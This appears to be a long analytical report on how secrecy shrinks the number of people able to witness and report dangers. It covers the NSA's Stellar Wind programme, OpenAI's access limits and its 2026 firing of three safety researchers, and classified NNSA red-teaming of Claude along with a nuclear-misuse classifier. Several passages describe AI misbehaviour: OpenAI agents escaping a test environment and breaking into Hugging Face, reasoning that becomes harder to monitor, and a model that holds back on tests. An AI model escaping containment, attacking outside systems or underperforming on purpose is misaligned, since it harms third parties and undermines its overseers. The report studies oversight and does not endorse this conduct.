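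According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), only three of the department's lawyers outside the FBI had access to the programme until mid-2003. They were the attorney general, John Ashcroft; James Baker, who ran the office that takes surveillance applications to the FISA court; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows. Yoo alone wrote the opinions that declared the programme lawful, and his supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know they existed. Ashcroft asked the White House to give access to his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff, but according to Gonzales it never did.

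The NSA's lawyers had access to the programme and thought it legal, but they could not read Yoo's opinions. When the agency's general counsel, Robert Deitz, asked for one, Addington refused but read him a paragraph or two over a secure telephone. On 8 December 2003 Addington also turned down the NSA's inspector general, Joel Brenner, who was preparing an audit, and its deputy general counsel, Vito Potenza. All three later said that this had not stopped them doing their jobs, though Brenner found it strange that the agency had to carry out a legally doubtful programme without seeing the legal theory behind it.

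The NSA's inspector general was cleared for the programme only in August 2002, ten months after it began. Deitz recalled that the president would not allow it sooner. Hayden thought it had seemed inappropriate before operations settled down. The inspector general's office soon found that some operators had broken the terms of the authorisation without knowing it, because Addington would not let them see those terms. In February 2003 it also learned of violations that the agency had never reported to its outside overseers. The rules required a report, but none of those overseers had the clearance to read it. Meanwhile the NSA had continued to state each quarter to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board that its director knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what the statements described.

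Congress and the FISA court received a little more information. The *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, lists about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, 17 of them before the press revealed the programme. Hayden said that nobody at these briefings suggested stopping the programme. Only the presiding judge of the FISA court had access to information about it.

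### How new lawyers found the faults

Yoo resigned in May 2003, and Patrick Philbin took over advising Ashcroft on the programme. Philbin could have relied on the existing opinions, but he checked them and soon saw that Yoo had left out a provision of FISA that lets the government tap communications without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. Yoo had assumed that FISA did not expressly apply to wartime operations, but this provision suggested otherwise.

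The opinions also misdescribed what the NSA was collecting. Philbin, who had a background in telecommunications law, discovered this during three visits to the agency that summer. For almost two years, NSA staff had known how the collection worked but could not read the opinions. The Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that Yoo had checked the opinions with the NSA when he wrote them. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, thought the NSA might have caught the mistakes early if it had seen the opinions.

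Philbin wanted Goldsmith, the head of the office, admitted because a new opinion would lack credibility without his approval. Addington said he would have been fine with leaving Goldsmith out, and made Philbin justify the request. Goldsmith was admitted on 17 November 2003, only the fifth Justice Department official outside the FBI to be admitted in more than two years. He criticised Yoo's opinions for also omitting the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a leading case on presidential power in wartime.

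The two lawyers moved cautiously. In August 2003 Philbin told Ashcroft that the reasoning was faulty but the conclusions were probably right, and that he could keep certifying the programme. Goldsmith gave similar advice in December and January. He also told Gonzales and Addington in December that he had serious doubts and needed more help. They answered that Philbin should work on the problem full time. They also resisted giving access to James Comey, who had just replaced Thompson as deputy attorney general. The White House gave way in late January 2004, and Comey received access on 17 February.

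### The confrontation of March 2004

The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. On 5 March Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions covered the programme. Goldsmith and Philbin reread the opinions in light of what they now knew about the collection and concluded that the opinions did not cover it. Ashcroft had gone into hospital with severe pancreatitis on 4 March, so the decision fell to Comey. At a White House meeting on 9 March, Cheney warned Comey that thousands of lives were at risk, but Comey refused to certify the programme as it stood.

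On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the authorisation to Ashcroft's room in intensive care. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had arrived minutes earlier. By their accounts, Ashcroft set out the legal objections and said that in any case Comey now held his powers. According to notes by Robert Mueller, the FBI director, Ashcroft also complained that the White House's secrecy rules had barred him from getting the advice he needed. Gonzales did not recall Ashcroft agreeing with Comey.

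Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Mueller, Goldsmith and several others prepared to resign. On 12 March Bush met Comey and complained that he was hearing about the problem at the last minute, although Goldsmith had raised it with the White House three months earlier. The officials who decided who could know about the programme also controlled what the president heard about it. Gonzales later said he would not have taken the lawyers' concerns to Bush earlier, because there was nothing yet for the president to act on.

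A week later Bush withdrew the authority for one of the four kinds of collection, bulk internet metadata, and the NSA stopped it on 26 March. In July the FISA court approved almost the same collection under a different legal theory, with limits on which data links the NSA could use and how many people could see the results. The lawyers had won a sounder legal basis and review by an outside judge, but the surveillance changed little. They also kept the dispute secret. Goldsmith worried at the time that mass resignations might cause a panic and expose the programme.

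### Thomas Tamm and the press

Baker, the lawyer who dealt with the FISA court, was not among those first told about the programme, but he noticed signs of it. An FBI colleague told him that something "spooky" was going on, and he then saw strange, unattributed language in an application to the court. Daniel Levin, an aide to Ashcroft and Mueller, pressed the White House to tell Baker about the programme. In January 2002 Baker refused to sign a second application of this kind, because he could not tell the judge where the information came from. Levin signed it instead, and Addington said that Baker should be fired. The White House then agreed to tell the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, about the programme.

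From then on, Baker's staff had to check every terrorism application for traces of the programme without knowing what they were looking for. They sent the NSA each passage that came from the agency, and the NSA wrote "yes" or "no" beside it. The marked cases went only to the presiding judge. Staff asked questions that their acting deputy, Peggy Skelly-Nolen, could not answer, because nobody had told her either. Some lawyers were so uneasy that she gave their cases to others.

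Thomas Tamm joined this office in 2003. He had a high security clearance but was not on the Stellar Wind list. He told *Newsweek* in 2008 that he noticed cases that only the attorney general could sign and only the presiding judge could see. When he asked about them, a supervisor told him to drop the subject and said she assumed that what was going on was illegal. He approached a former colleague who worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, but she would not discuss it. In the spring of 2004 he called Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* from a pay phone in a Washington subway station. He did not know how the surveillance worked, but he could say that something was bypassing the court.

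Lichtblau and James Risen had a story by the autumn of 2004, but officials argued that it would harm national security, and the paper's editors held it for more than a year. It appeared on 16 December 2005 and drew on nearly a dozen current and former officials, so Tamm was one source among several. Bush confirmed the programme the next day. In January 2006 the NSA briefed the other judges of the FISA court for the first time, and a telephone company that had been supplying call records asked to do so under a court order. By January 2007 the court had taken over authorising all four kinds of collection, and Bush's last authorisation lapsed on 1 February.

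FBI agents searched Tamm's house in August 2007. The Justice Department dropped the case in 2011 without charging him, but in 2016 he accepted a public censure from the District of Columbia's highest court for revealing a client's confidences. The leak investigation also reached people who had used an approved channel. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of three former NSA employees and a former congressional aide who had complained to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2002 about waste in a different NSA programme. Prosecutors never charged any of the four, but in 2010 they charged Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped with the complaint, under the Espionage Act. They settled for a misdemeanour a year later.

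### The lawful routes for classified complaints

The main American law for government whistleblowers, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, excludes the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives their employees and contractors a separate route to Congress. It covers an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law in an intelligence activity, but not policy disagreements. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and send it to the head of the agency. The head then has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

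Despite its name, the 1998 act did not forbid retaliation. President Barack Obama banned it in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19. The directive bars intelligence agencies from punishing employees who report concerns through approved channels, and bars any federal agency from revoking a security clearance for that reason. Losing a clearance can end a career. An employee who suffers retaliation can appeal to an inspector general and then to a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

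Congress put the main protections into law in 2014. It extended the job protections to contractors in January 2018, too late for Edward Snowden, a contractor when he disclosed NSA documents in 2013. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although an inspector general had found it credible and urgent. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. None of these rules protects someone who goes to the press, as Tamm did.

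All these routes need a recipient who is allowed to hear the complaint, which requires both a top-secret clearance and a place on the compartment's access list. Until August 2002, an NSA analyst with doubts about Stellar Wind could not lawfully have described it to the agency's own inspector general. The Justice Department's inspector general had no staff on the list until 2006, after the programme had become public. A complaint under the 1998 act would have gone through Hayden, who kept direct control of the programme, much as Szilard's petition went through Groves. It would then have reached committees whose leaders Hayden had already briefed.

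Tamm had no information from inside the compartment, so he could have reported his suspicions to the department's inspector general without disclosing any. But the investigators would have needed White House approval to find out whether he was right, and by asking for it they would have alerted the officials who controlled access that someone was complaining.

### What the short list achieved

This history can be read as reassuring. Lawyers inside the government found the programme's faults and forced a change, and the public learned of it while the president who had ordered it was still in office. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, even 3,033 people would have had only about a 5% chance of exposing it in those four years. The access list also doesn't explain the whole delay. Tamm called the *Times* after about two and a half years, and the newspaper's decision to wait accounts for more than a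 year of the rest.

But the correction depended on luck. The White House had wanted Yoo to succeed Bybee as head of the Office of Legal Counsel, but Ashcroft blocked the appointment. If Yoo had got the post, he would have been in charge of reviewing his own opinions. Goldsmith also thought that 99 out of 100 lawyers in Philbin's position would have relied on Yoo's work. If that is even roughly right, admitting one or two more lawyers in 2001 might have changed nothing, and the department would have needed its usual process, in which two deputies and the head of the office read every opinion.

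That process can fail too. At least three lawyers from the same office, including Bybee and Philbin, worked on or supervised the opinions for the CIA's secret interrogation programme. Goldsmith later withdrew the best known of those opinions as well. Having more readers makes it more likely that someone will catch a mistake, but these readers all worked for the same client and feared another attack.

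The White House seems to have gained little security by keeping the lawyers out. Gonzales said that operators were essential, while extra lawyers added less because they would all have opinions. The Justice Department's inspector general answered that a few more lawyers could hardly have endangered a secret that hundreds of operators already shared. Addington's restrictions make more sense as a way to avoid lawyers' objections than to keep the programme from spies.

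The wrong was a legal one, so a lawyer could recognise it by comparing a legal opinion with a statute and an account of what the NSA did. Even lawyers who saw very little could sense the risk. One internet company that the NSA approached in 2002 asked for the attorney general's written assurance and eventually declined to take part because it feared being sued. Another company's general counsel wanted outside advice in 2003, and the NSA ended the talks to avoid telling anyone else about the programme. Someone reviewing a classified test of an AI model would have no text like a statute that defines what counts as a fault.

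Recognising the programme's problems also required time to study the documents. When Goldsmith was admitted to the programme, he received a briefing of about five minutes and left thinking the programme did not seem so bad. He changed his mind after three weeks of reading. Members of Congress mostly had only briefings. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, Lamberth's successor on the FISA court, was allowed to read a short legal memorandum but not to keep it for study.

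## OpenAI's limits on internal access and its firing of three safety researchers

In the summer of 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began restricting what its employees could learn about its most valuable projects, to keep its methods from competitors and spies. The rules also determine which employees can see signs of danger. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after a leak inquiry. The firings may affect whether employees who still see such signs will talk about them.

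### Information tenting

The Financial Times described the rules in July 2025, relying on unnamed people close to the company. Under a policy known as "information tenting", only employees cleared for a project could see its code and data or join conversations about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises the newspaper's report. The policy applied to o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Only staff cleared for o1, then code-named "Strawberry", could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

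OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some doors and kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers. Its other systems followed a "deny-by-default" rule, so nothing could connect to an outside network without explicit approval. These measures did little to reduce the number of people who could witness dangers. Keeping a computer offline limits where data can go, but anyone allowed to use it can still read what is on the screen. Denying internet access by default should also help to contain AI agents. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, so the rule either did not cover that environment or failed there.

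Tenting is the measure that reduces how many people have access to information, and staff found it hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Teams struggled to collaborate and development slowed. The same person said OpenAI later began giving more people access to the information they needed, without giving them access to the rest.

The change probably made it easier to get work done, but its effect on witnesses is less clear. The old "everything or nothing" rule was frustrating, but it gave the people inside a tent the whole picture, and the need-to-know rule that replaced it may not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people in a tent all know the same three facts about a model. The company then loosens the rules, so that ten managers know all three facts and each fact is also known to a separate group of 100 people who know only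 that one. If a single fact is enough to reveal a danger, the number of possible witnesses rises from 50 to 110, and at the 0.5% reporting rate used earlier, the chance of a report rises from 22% to 42%. If the danger shows only when someone puts all three facts together, the number of possible witnesses falls to ten and the chance of a report falls to 5%.

### Why an AI company might keep secrets from its staff

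The most valuable thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, published the best-known guidance on protecting weights, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them, and setting up programmes to detect insider threats.

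A company could follow nearly all of this advice without reducing the number of people able to report dangers. Safety researchers need to run a model and read its transcripts, but they rarely need to take a copy of it.

Methods are harder to protect, because anyone who remembers them can take them out of the building. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and amounted to a few lines of code. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it, the New York Times reported the following year. To protect such secrets, a company has to restrict conversation among its employees, but colleagues also use that conversation to piece together a danger that none of them sees alone.

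Insiders also pose a real threat. McKay mentions Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. In 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where the company held sensitive meetings, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

Limiting each employee's access helps even when every employee is loyal, because an intruder who takes over one person's account can then read less. This matters more if the outer defences are weak, and OpenAI's were. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that outside researchers broke in with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, in less than 72 hours.

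One reported motive for the 2025 crackdown doesn't explain tenting well. OpenAI sped up its security changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Distillation needs only access to the answers, which DeepSeek could get as a customer, so keeping employees out of a project does nothing to prevent it. The problem has continued, and OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting "a coordinated model-distillation campaign". The DeepSeek episode might still have persuaded managers that determined rivals would try other methods too.

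The security case for secrecy is weakest for safety test results, because a rival can do little with the news that a model misbehaves. But some worrying results can't be explained without describing the method that caused them, and the 2026 firings began with a secret of this kind.

### Access limits at other developers

Other large developers' 2025 safety policies focus more on protecting model weights than on limiting what staff may know. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. In its February 2025 revision of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels to recommend stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. In the framework it published that August, xAI promised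 enough security to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 went further. If Meta judged a model to be high-risk, it would not release the model and would limit access to a core research team. If the risk was critical, Meta would stop development and give access only to a small number of experts. These limits make sense as protection against theft, but they also mean that the fewest people would be able to report problems with the models Meta considered most dangerous. Whether anyone else learned of a problem would then depend largely on who the experts were and whether they could tell others what they found.

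Anthropic's 2025 policy partly addressed this problem by committing the company to give ordinary staff summaries of its reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, with the most sensitive details removed. The company also committed to showing a fuller version to a smaller group so that they could raise safety concerns. An engineer who reads a summary has not seen the evidence itself, but might notice that the summary conflicts with something they have seen. The weakness is that the people who write the summary choose what goes into it.

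### How OpenAI looks for leaks

The Decoder notes that the account of OpenAI's leak-tracing version of ChatGPT came from a single person familiar with the matter. It also says the tool may be based on an internal agent whose design OpenAI's engineers had recently presented. The agent draws on Slack messages and Google Docs, and lets employees analyse company data by asking questions in ordinary language.

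Such a tool can combine information from teams that need-to-know rules keep apart. In principle, the company could use it to find signs of danger scattered across those teams as well as to find leakers, though the security team would have to choose to look for those signs.

OpenAI fired two people over alleged leaks before it had this tool. The Decoder reported in April 2024 that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger thezvi discussed soon afterwards in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending its board a memo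 on poor security, and had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing.

Aschenbrenner considered the document harmless, but the company did not. An employee who removes the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it relies on their own judgement of what is sensitive, and may learn only afterwards that the company disagrees. The question of what counts as sensitive came up again in 2026.

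### The Astra article and the inquiry

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI, and they describe their jobs in a letter they later published, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak studied whether people could still rely on a model's chain of thought to reveal what it was doing, and had helped find out why this had become harder with the Astra class, OpenAI's newest models. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that departs from what their developers intend, and took part in the company's investigation of the attack. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* later adopted.

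Before they joined OpenAI, the three started a position paper with researchers from several companies, arguing that readable chains of thought were a valuable but fragile opportunity for AI safety. So they were well placed to see the loss of readable reasoning as a danger sign.

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about the technique behind Astra. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but left less of its reasoning visible to people. OpenAI had reason to regard a way to build better models as a trade secret, but outsiders also had reason to want to know about it because it made the model harder to monitor.

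In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected that the company seemed to be making changes that would make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat the kind of investigation that had followed the Hugging Face attack. He asked for answers by 24 September and called for mandatory independent audits. The public had a strong interest in the article's subject, whatever harm the article did to OpenAI.

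OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. In September, according to Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the company's security team held meetings with the three researchers. It asked each of them to unlock their own phone and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been messaging an outside safety researcher, reportedly with messages set to disappear. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

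Greenblatt had recently worked inside OpenAI's offices as a contractor for METR. He and two METR employees spent a total of six days there studying how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, and METR stated that, apart from cases it noted, the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

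The redaction step may explain why OpenAI would object to a private conversation with someone it had let into the building. In a formal investigation, the company can check what information leaves, but it cannot check a disappearing message or establish afterwards what was in it. The employee cannot prove that the message was harmless either. Many people who work on sensitive subjects use disappearing messages out of habit, so their use is only weak evidence that someone had something to hide.

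### The dismissals and the letter

Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct, but OpenAI did not publish an example.

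The researchers published their four-page letter on 8 October. They addressed it to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted within the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that had been normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, nobody at the company could tell what was allowed.

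They also asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company. They feared OpenAI would use their case to justify ending its work with METR or giving external auditors much less access.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes the account each of them posted on social media. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job.

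Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so.

Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter says he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

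OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI still did not say what information the three had mishandled. When it spoke to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he was told.

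The details about phones and Signal came out later in October. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. That establishes what they had argued for at work, but not that OpenAI fired them for it.

### What the public evidence supports

Several facts count against the idea that OpenAI set out to punish safety advocates. The inquiry began with the publication of what looked like a design secret, and most companies would have tried to trace the source. The arrest over the bugged meeting room would have made the security team more wary. The reason Wang reports has no obvious connection with safety. 394 OpenAI employees, including the chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the company evidently tolerated some kinds of public advocacy.

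OpenAI's account also has gaps. The company has accused three people of serious misconduct without publicly identifying any document or message. It may have good reasons, since describing a leaked secret can make the leak worse and employers rarely discuss dismissals in detail. But outsiders then have to rely on the word of a company that has an interest in being believed. The researchers have the same interest, and they have not published the messages either.

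Both sides could also be partly right. OpenAI may have had strict written policies that managers did not enforce when safety staff talked informally with outside specialists. After the Astra article, the company may have begun to enforce the policies as written. Employees would then have broken clear rules by doing what had been normal a month before. This fits the public statements reasonably well, but it is a guess.

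Even a fair inquiry would probably have reached these people. An investigator looking for the source of the Astra article would start with employees who knew why the model's reasoning had become harder to read and who regularly talked to outsiders. Korbak's job required both, so he would have been flagged whether or not he had told anyone anything. Most engineers who worked on the design had less reason to talk to outside safety organisations, so they would have looked less suspicious. Leak inquiries can therefore focus most on the staff a company employs to understand dangers and discuss them with outsiders.

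### Fewer witnesses, and less willing ones

In the formula given earlier, tenting lowers n, the number of witnesses. A leak inquiry that ends in dismissals also lowers n slightly, by removing people, but its larger effect is probably on p, the chance that each remaining witness delivers a warning.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty people at OpenAI understood why Astra's reasoning had become harder to read, and that each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them would give a warning would be about 9.5%. Dismissing three of them would lower it to 8.2%. If the dismissals also frightened the other seventeen enough to cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, it would fall to 1.7%. Most of the drop comes from fear, and the same would be true in any similar example unless the company dismissed a large share of the group.

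Korbak and colleagues, who are not neutral observers, report that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until then. Still, uncertainty about the rules could plausibly have this effect. Employees who do not know exactly what is forbidden will probably avoid outside specialists altogether, even for conversations the company would have allowed.

The firings do not seem to have silenced everyone, as staff kept talking to the press. On 3 November Reuters, citing five people familiar with the company, reported that employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Later that month, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios about their fears over unreleased models.

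But an employee who anonymously tells a journalist that colleagues are worried is harder to identify than one who shows a specialist technical evidence, because hundreds of employees may share the worry while only a few had access to the evidence. Outside evaluators need that evidence to judge whether the worry is justified. If fear mainly discourages employees from sharing it, the public could keep hearing that insiders are alarmed while learning less about why.

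OpenAI remains open to some outsiders. On 2 November it announced that researchers from a firm called Cathedral Systems would work with its teams and models in a security sprint. Such researchers can prevent a great deal of harm by finding weaknesses in a company's defences, and some may notice signs of danger in the models. But METR had a different task, which was to work out independently why the agents had behaved as they did.

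The remaining route is to warn managers, and at OpenAI that had already failed at least once. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not doing enough about security. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. The story appeared on 29 September, two days before news of the firings. Anyone at OpenAI who read both had reason to doubt that an internal warning would work, and a new reason to fear talking to someone outside.

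## Classified testing and government use of AI models

When OpenAI let METR study the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could decide what METR saw and published. A company loses that choice once evidence about its model is classified. This has happened to Anthropic. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested what Anthropic's model Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

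### Information that is secret from the moment it exists

Most classified information is secret because an official decided that it should be. Under the executive order on ordinary classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes some information secret without such a decision. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. On the government's reading, a correct and undeclassified detail of a bomb is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out in a library. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

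The courts have never settled whether the rule can bind private citizens in this way. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

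A language model could raise the same problem. If Claude combined public facts into a correct detail of a weapon, its answer might be Restricted Data, but an Anthropic employee who read it could not tell, because only someone who already knows the secret can check it. Energy Department policy forbids that person to confirm the answer to anyone without clearance, because confirming it would reveal which of several rumours is true. Detailed test results could also reveal secrets, because a list of the weapons questions that Claude got right, with its answers, would be a partial design manual.

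### How the NNSA tested Claude

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its staff red-teamed the models by trying to get them to give information useful for building weapons. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model, and Amazon's cloud business helped prepare Claude for it. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, but there is no public sign that it did.

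Anthropic explained the arrangement in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report published with the model in May 2025. The company ran no nuclear tests of its own and did not publish the NNSA's results. To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gave Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". Staff without clearance could therefore learn roughly how Claude had done and what the government wanted them to change, but probably not which answers had worried the testers. The public record does not show how many people ran the tests, or whether any Anthropic employee had a clearance and saw more.

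The same system card contains far more about biological weapons than about nuclear weapons, and a reader of the nuclear passage cannot tell whether Claude did well or badly. In one biological trial, people wrote plans to acquire a weapon. Those without Claude scored 25% on average and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, though every plan contained critical failures. Partly because of this trial, Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it applied them. The company kept some thresholds and results from the public but gave its outside testers the complete assessment, so many people inside and outside Anthropic could have objected if it had ignored the biological results.

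Less has since been made public. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, mention only chemical and biological weapons. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of Claude. The outcome of the review does not appear to be public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, lists chapters on chemical, biological and cyber risks but none on nuclear risk. It is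 unclear whether the NNSA is still testing Claude.

### The nuclear classifier

The partnership's most detailed public product is a classifier, software that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and concerning to monitor for misuse by customers. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch on 21 August 2025.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish someone developing a weapon from someone asking about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it, and the team used it to build the classifier. Anthropic did not want to give the NNSA its customers' conversations, and the NNSA could not reveal secrets, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning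 AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The NNSA checked the classifier's results, then Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

In this test the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and it classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that the test contained few harmless prompts. All the errors were concerning prompts that the classifier missed. They made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so about 73% of the set (3.8 ÷ 5.2) was concerning. Out of 300 prompts, that would leave about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

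Most real conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags mistaken. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were concerning and the false-alarm rate were 1%, about ten of every eleven flags would be mistaken. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, some of the flagged conversations were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also detected deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

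Secrecy imposes a more basic limit. The builders knew only the signs that the NNSA could share, so the 94.8% figure covers only the dangers that the NNSA could describe to them. If a line of questioning is dangerous because of a fact too secret for the list, the classifier may miss it, and the people who maintain it would not know that anything was missing.

### What the NNSA's experts add, and whom they cannot ask

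Before the tests, probably nobody could recognise signs of nuclear danger in Claude's answers. Anthropic's staff could read the answers but could not tell a working design from a plausible mistake. The government's weapons scientists had the knowledge to do so, but they were not free to discuss secrets with a commercial chatbot over the internet. Hiring a retired weapons scientist would not have solved this, because the duty of secrecy lasts for life. In the formula given earlier, n was about zero, and putting a copy of Claude in a secure room raised it. The Army's decision to let Segrè into Oak Ridge had the same effect.

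Experts on weapons are not usually experts on AI models. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested a version without the usual safeguards and found that it still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Staff who study the model could account for this when reading the scores. A poor score on a nuclear test could mean that Claude lacked the knowledge or that it held back. To tell which, someone who knows the physics and someone who knows the model would need to read the same transcript. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has described such a review.

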